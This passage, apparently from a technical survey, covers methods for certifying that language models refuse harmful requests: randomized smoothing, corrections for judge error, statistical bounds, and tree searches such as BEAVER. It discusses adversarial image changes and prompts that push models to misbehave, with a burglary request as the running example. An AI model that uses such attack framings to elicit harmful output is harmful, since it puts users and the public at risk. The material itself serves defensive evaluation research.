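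A useful threshold of 0.99 would require $\beta$ to be at least 0.99 for a single swap. About 92% of the altered copies of the locked-house request would then be completely blank, so the certified chatbot would mostly be answering empty prompts. The first-word target, with 50,257 tokens, is stricter still and would leave all but about one copy in 6,000 blank. Chen and colleagues therefore certified only detectors, which they call an "ad hoc workaround".

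An operator who can run the judge on every answer can take a simpler approach and replace each rejected answer with a fixed refusal. Everything the system shows then passes the judge, whatever the prompt, without any search over prompts or answers. The judge could still be wrong about answers that an attacker has influenced, so the problem of classifier robustness remains, but on longer texts. This approach is also unavailable when users run the model themselves.

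### Treating an answer as a class

Smoothing takes a vote over possible outcomes, so there must be only a small number of them. If every distinct text counted as its own outcome, two refusals that differed by a comma would split the vote. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* by grouping the answers. They studied models that take an image and a text and write an answer, and added Gaussian noise only to the image.

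The paper suggests three ways to group the answers. A judge can label each answer harmful or harmless. A robot's controller can map each answer to one of a fixed list of actions, such as opening the gripper. For general questions, a second language model can compare each new answer with the earlier ones and add a vote to any that means the same thing. After grouping, the usual Gaussian guarantee applies to the winning group.

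The guarantee concerns the judge's labels, so Seferis and colleagues also work out what it implies about the answers themselves. Let $p$ be the true share of harmless answers, $q$ the share that the judge labels harmless, and $\varepsilon$ the judge's error rate. If the judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions, then

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

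With $q = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true share is 0.875. Such errors always pull the measured share towards one half. So if $q$ is above 0.5 and the judge is right more often than not, $p$ is at least $q$, and a developer can use $q$ as a lower limit on $p$ without knowing $\varepsilon$.

This result assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, which may not be true of real judges. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmful, and the judge recognizes every harmless answer but also labels a third of the harmful ones harmless, perhaps because they open with a warning. It then labels 40% + 20% = 60% of the answers harmless. Its overall error rate is 20%, but the formula puts the true share of harmless answers at 67% when it is 40%. The certificate is still valid for the judge's labels, but it is wrong about how many answers are harmful.

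Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 as the judge, against attacks that alter an image to make the model comply with a harmful request. Using 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors and gave about half the certified radius they got from 10,000. They couldn't certify at least one request because the model mostly gave harmful answers to it.

These certificates also guarantee only that a majority of the answers are harmless. Almost half could be harmful, so an operator who shows one at random might show a harmful one. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces the number of synonym swaps that can be certified. In the earlier example with noise on word embeddings, 100,000 unanimous copies certified 15 swaps at a threshold of 0.5, but would certify only two at 0.99.

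Seferis and colleagues test only changes to the image. They note that the noise could be added to text embeddings, but leave changes to words and characters to future work. The grouping step would work unchanged for synonym swaps.

### Bounding the risk for one prompt

Other researchers fix the prompt and study all the answers a model might give, because one refusal reveals little about the rest. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes this argument in its title. It defines a model's "harmful reachability" as the total probability of harmful answers within a given length, and approximates it using the most likely continuations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful ones more often. Both methods give estimates, which could be too low.

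The simplest rigorous method is to sample answers and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the largest harm probability that would still leave a reasonable chance, such as 2.5%, of seeing as few harmful answers as the sample contains. The lower limit works the same way in the other direction. If none of $n$ answers is harmful, the interval with 95% confidence is

$$\left[\,0,\; 1 - 0.025^{1/n}\,\right].$$

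For the bank-robbery question, Nazeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 generated tokens, enough for a few dozen answers. At a temperature of 0.4, none of the answers was harmful, so the probability of a harmful answer was between 0 and 10%. The lower limit stays at zero until a harmful answer appears, which can take millions of samples.

The researchers' own method searches for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to appear. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Before the search, the researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from an unrestricted model and average the tested model's internal activations on each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm.

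The search scores each unfinished text by its probability and by how closely its activations match that direction. It takes the highest-scoring text and extends it with each of the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. When the oracle labels a text harmful, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it, because no continuation can make it harmless. Half the budget goes to this search and the other half to completing the most promising unfinished texts.

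The total is a valid lower limit on the probability of harm because it adds up the probabilities of different harmful texts that the model can produce. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer of these texts, and the limit is lower but still valid. For the bank-robbery question, the limit was $1.34 \times 10^{-6}$, so the true probability is at least one in 750,000. At exactly that probability, someone would need about 500,000 attempts for an even chance of getting a harmful answer.

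This proves that harmful answers exist, but not that they are rare. For Phi-4 and a question about the ingredients of an explosive, the search raised the lower limit to only about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ at a temperature of 1, while the upper limit from sampling was 26%. The oracle in that test was a list of banned chemical names, so a refusal that mentioned one would also have counted as harmful.

### Searching the tree from both sides

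BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues, gives both a lower and an upper limit, with no statistical error. It also builds a tree of answers, but keeps a record of the probability it hasn't explored yet. Suppose it has found these answers to the locked-house request:

| Answer | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.70 | refusal |
| "I'm sorry, but no." | 0.15 | refusal |
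| "I can't recommend this, but burglars usually ..." | 0.03 | harmful |
| Everything not yet explored | 0.12 | unknown |

The probability of a refusal is at least 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. It is at most 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, which would be the true value if all the unexplored answers were refusals. These limits prove that the model meets a threshold of 0.8 and fails one of 0.99. A threshold of 0.9 lies between the two limits, so the result is "unknown" until the search explores more of the tree.

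Running the model once on an unfinished text gives the probability of every possible next token. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished text and stops when none has a probability above $\varepsilon$, the tolerance. The probabilities of texts of the same length sum to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of them can have a probability above $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.001 and answers of up to 32 tokens, the search therefore needs at most 32,000 runs, even though there are $10^{165}$ possible answers. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that extends one text at a time can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs.

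The tolerance limits the probability of each unexplored text, not their total. If a model always has two equally likely next tokens, there are 1,024 possible texts after ten tokens, each with a probability just under 0.001. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 therefore stops after 1,023 runs without reaching any verdict. Real models are more predictable, but the search can still leave much of the probability unexplored. On a coding task with Qwen3-4B, the average gap between the two limits was 0.39 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.25 at 0.001 and 0.15 at 0.0001. The number of runs per prompt rose from 219 to 1,161 and then 6,126.

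In a 2026 revision of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions that pushed the model to misbehave. The program classed a prompt as risky if the probability of an acceptable answer was provably below 90%, and as safe if it was provably at least 90%. The table gives the number of prompts in each class.

| Model | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Unknown | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Unknown |
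|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a program that sampled whole answers and added up their probabilities, and it needed less than a quarter as many runs of the model. The largest model it handled has 70 billion parameters, thousands of times as many as the text transformers that other verifiers have handled. BEAVER can handle a model this large because it only runs the model and never has to bound the calculation inside it. However, it needs the probabilities of the next tokens, which many companies don't give to customers.

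Refusals may be harder to certify than these results suggest. The search can stop as soon as an answer turns toxic, but a refusal isn't final until the answer ends, because the model might still comply. There are also many ways to phrase a refusal, and each may be too improbable for the search to explore. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this when they tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, they collected 301 chains of reasoning in which the model decided to refuse a toxic request. They proved the answer safe after only one of these and risky after nine, and could not determine which it was for the other 291.

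The verdicts also depend on how the operator samples. When Qwen3-4B always took the most probable token, no prompt remained unknown and 31 were risky on the toxicity task, compared with 52 when it sampled from its full distribution. A certificate for one sampling setting doesn't apply to another. The verdicts depend on the judge as well. In an earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, raising the toxicity score that counted as a violation from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts from 243 to 201 out of 318. Repeating an identical run also changed three to six verdicts in 300, because the software that served the model returned slightly different probabilities each time.

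### The cost for every rewording

BEAVER could check all 288 locked-house prompts in 20 to 23 minutes at the speeds Wadhwa and colleagues report. Their averages are 4.2 seconds per prompt for toxic text and 4.7 for code, with one H100 processor working on 32 prompts at once (two processors for the 70-billion-parameter model). If every prompt came out safe, the result would be a certificate for $B(x)$ that also covered the random choice of answers. But it would apply only to the first 32 tokens of each answer, and useful instructions for a burglar could come later.

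For $10^{31}$ prompts, the same work would take about $10^{24}$ years, or $10^{18}$ years with a million processors. The tree search makes the huge number of possible answers manageable, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

Sampling has the same limitation, although it can handle longer answers. To show with 99% confidence that a single prompt has a harm probability below 1%, a tester needs 459 answers with no harmful ones among them. To have 99% confidence in all 288 results together, the tester can divide the permitted error of 1% among them, which requires

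$$n \ge \frac{\ln(288/0.01)}{-\ln(0.99)} \approx 1{,}022$$

answers per prompt, or about 294,000 in total. That is feasible for a model that reliably refuses. With $10^{31}$ prompts, each would need about 7,600 answers. The cost per prompt grows slowly, so statistical confidence isn't the obstacle. The tester would still have to visit every prompt.

### Covering prompts and answers together

The closest published result is another experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues, who describe it as the first certificate to cover both a distribution of prompts and the full distribution of answers to each. They treated their 300 prompts per task as a random sample from a larger set and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in that larger set. For toxic text, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 90% of prompts in the larger set were risky for Gemma-3-12B, and at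 least 14% for Qwen3-4B.

This is a statement about a share of the prompts, like the earlier sampling results for rewordings. Even if all 300 sampled prompts had been safe, the 99% confidence bound would still have allowed up to 1.5% of the set to be risky or unknown. The sets in this experiment had only 4,096 to 10,000 prompts each, so at the reported speeds BEAVER could have checked every prompt in a set in six hours or less per model, without a statistical estimate.

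Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. Chen and colleagues define a judge-based target that in theory covers both prompts and answers, but they didn't certify any model with it. No one appears to have published a proof that a chatbot refuses every prompt in a large synonym set with high probability.

In principle, a verifier could combine the tree of answers with regions in embedding space. For each token $t_i$ of a refusal $t_1 \dots t_n$, it would find the lowest probability that the token has under any wording of the prompt. The product of these is a lower limit on the probability of the whole refusal, whichever wording the attacker chooses. Adding up the limits for a set $T$ of different refusals gives

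$$P(\text{the model refuses } x') \;\ge\; \sum_{t \in T} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{z \in B(x)} P(t_i \mid z, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x).$$

If a model had one standard refusal of ten tokens, and each token had a probability of at least 0.999 under every wording, the model would refuse each prompt with a probability of at least 0.99. The verifier would need ten proofs, however many prompts the set contained. But each proof would have to bound the output of a full-sized chatbot over a synonym set, which is far beyond what the transformer verifiers described earlier can do.
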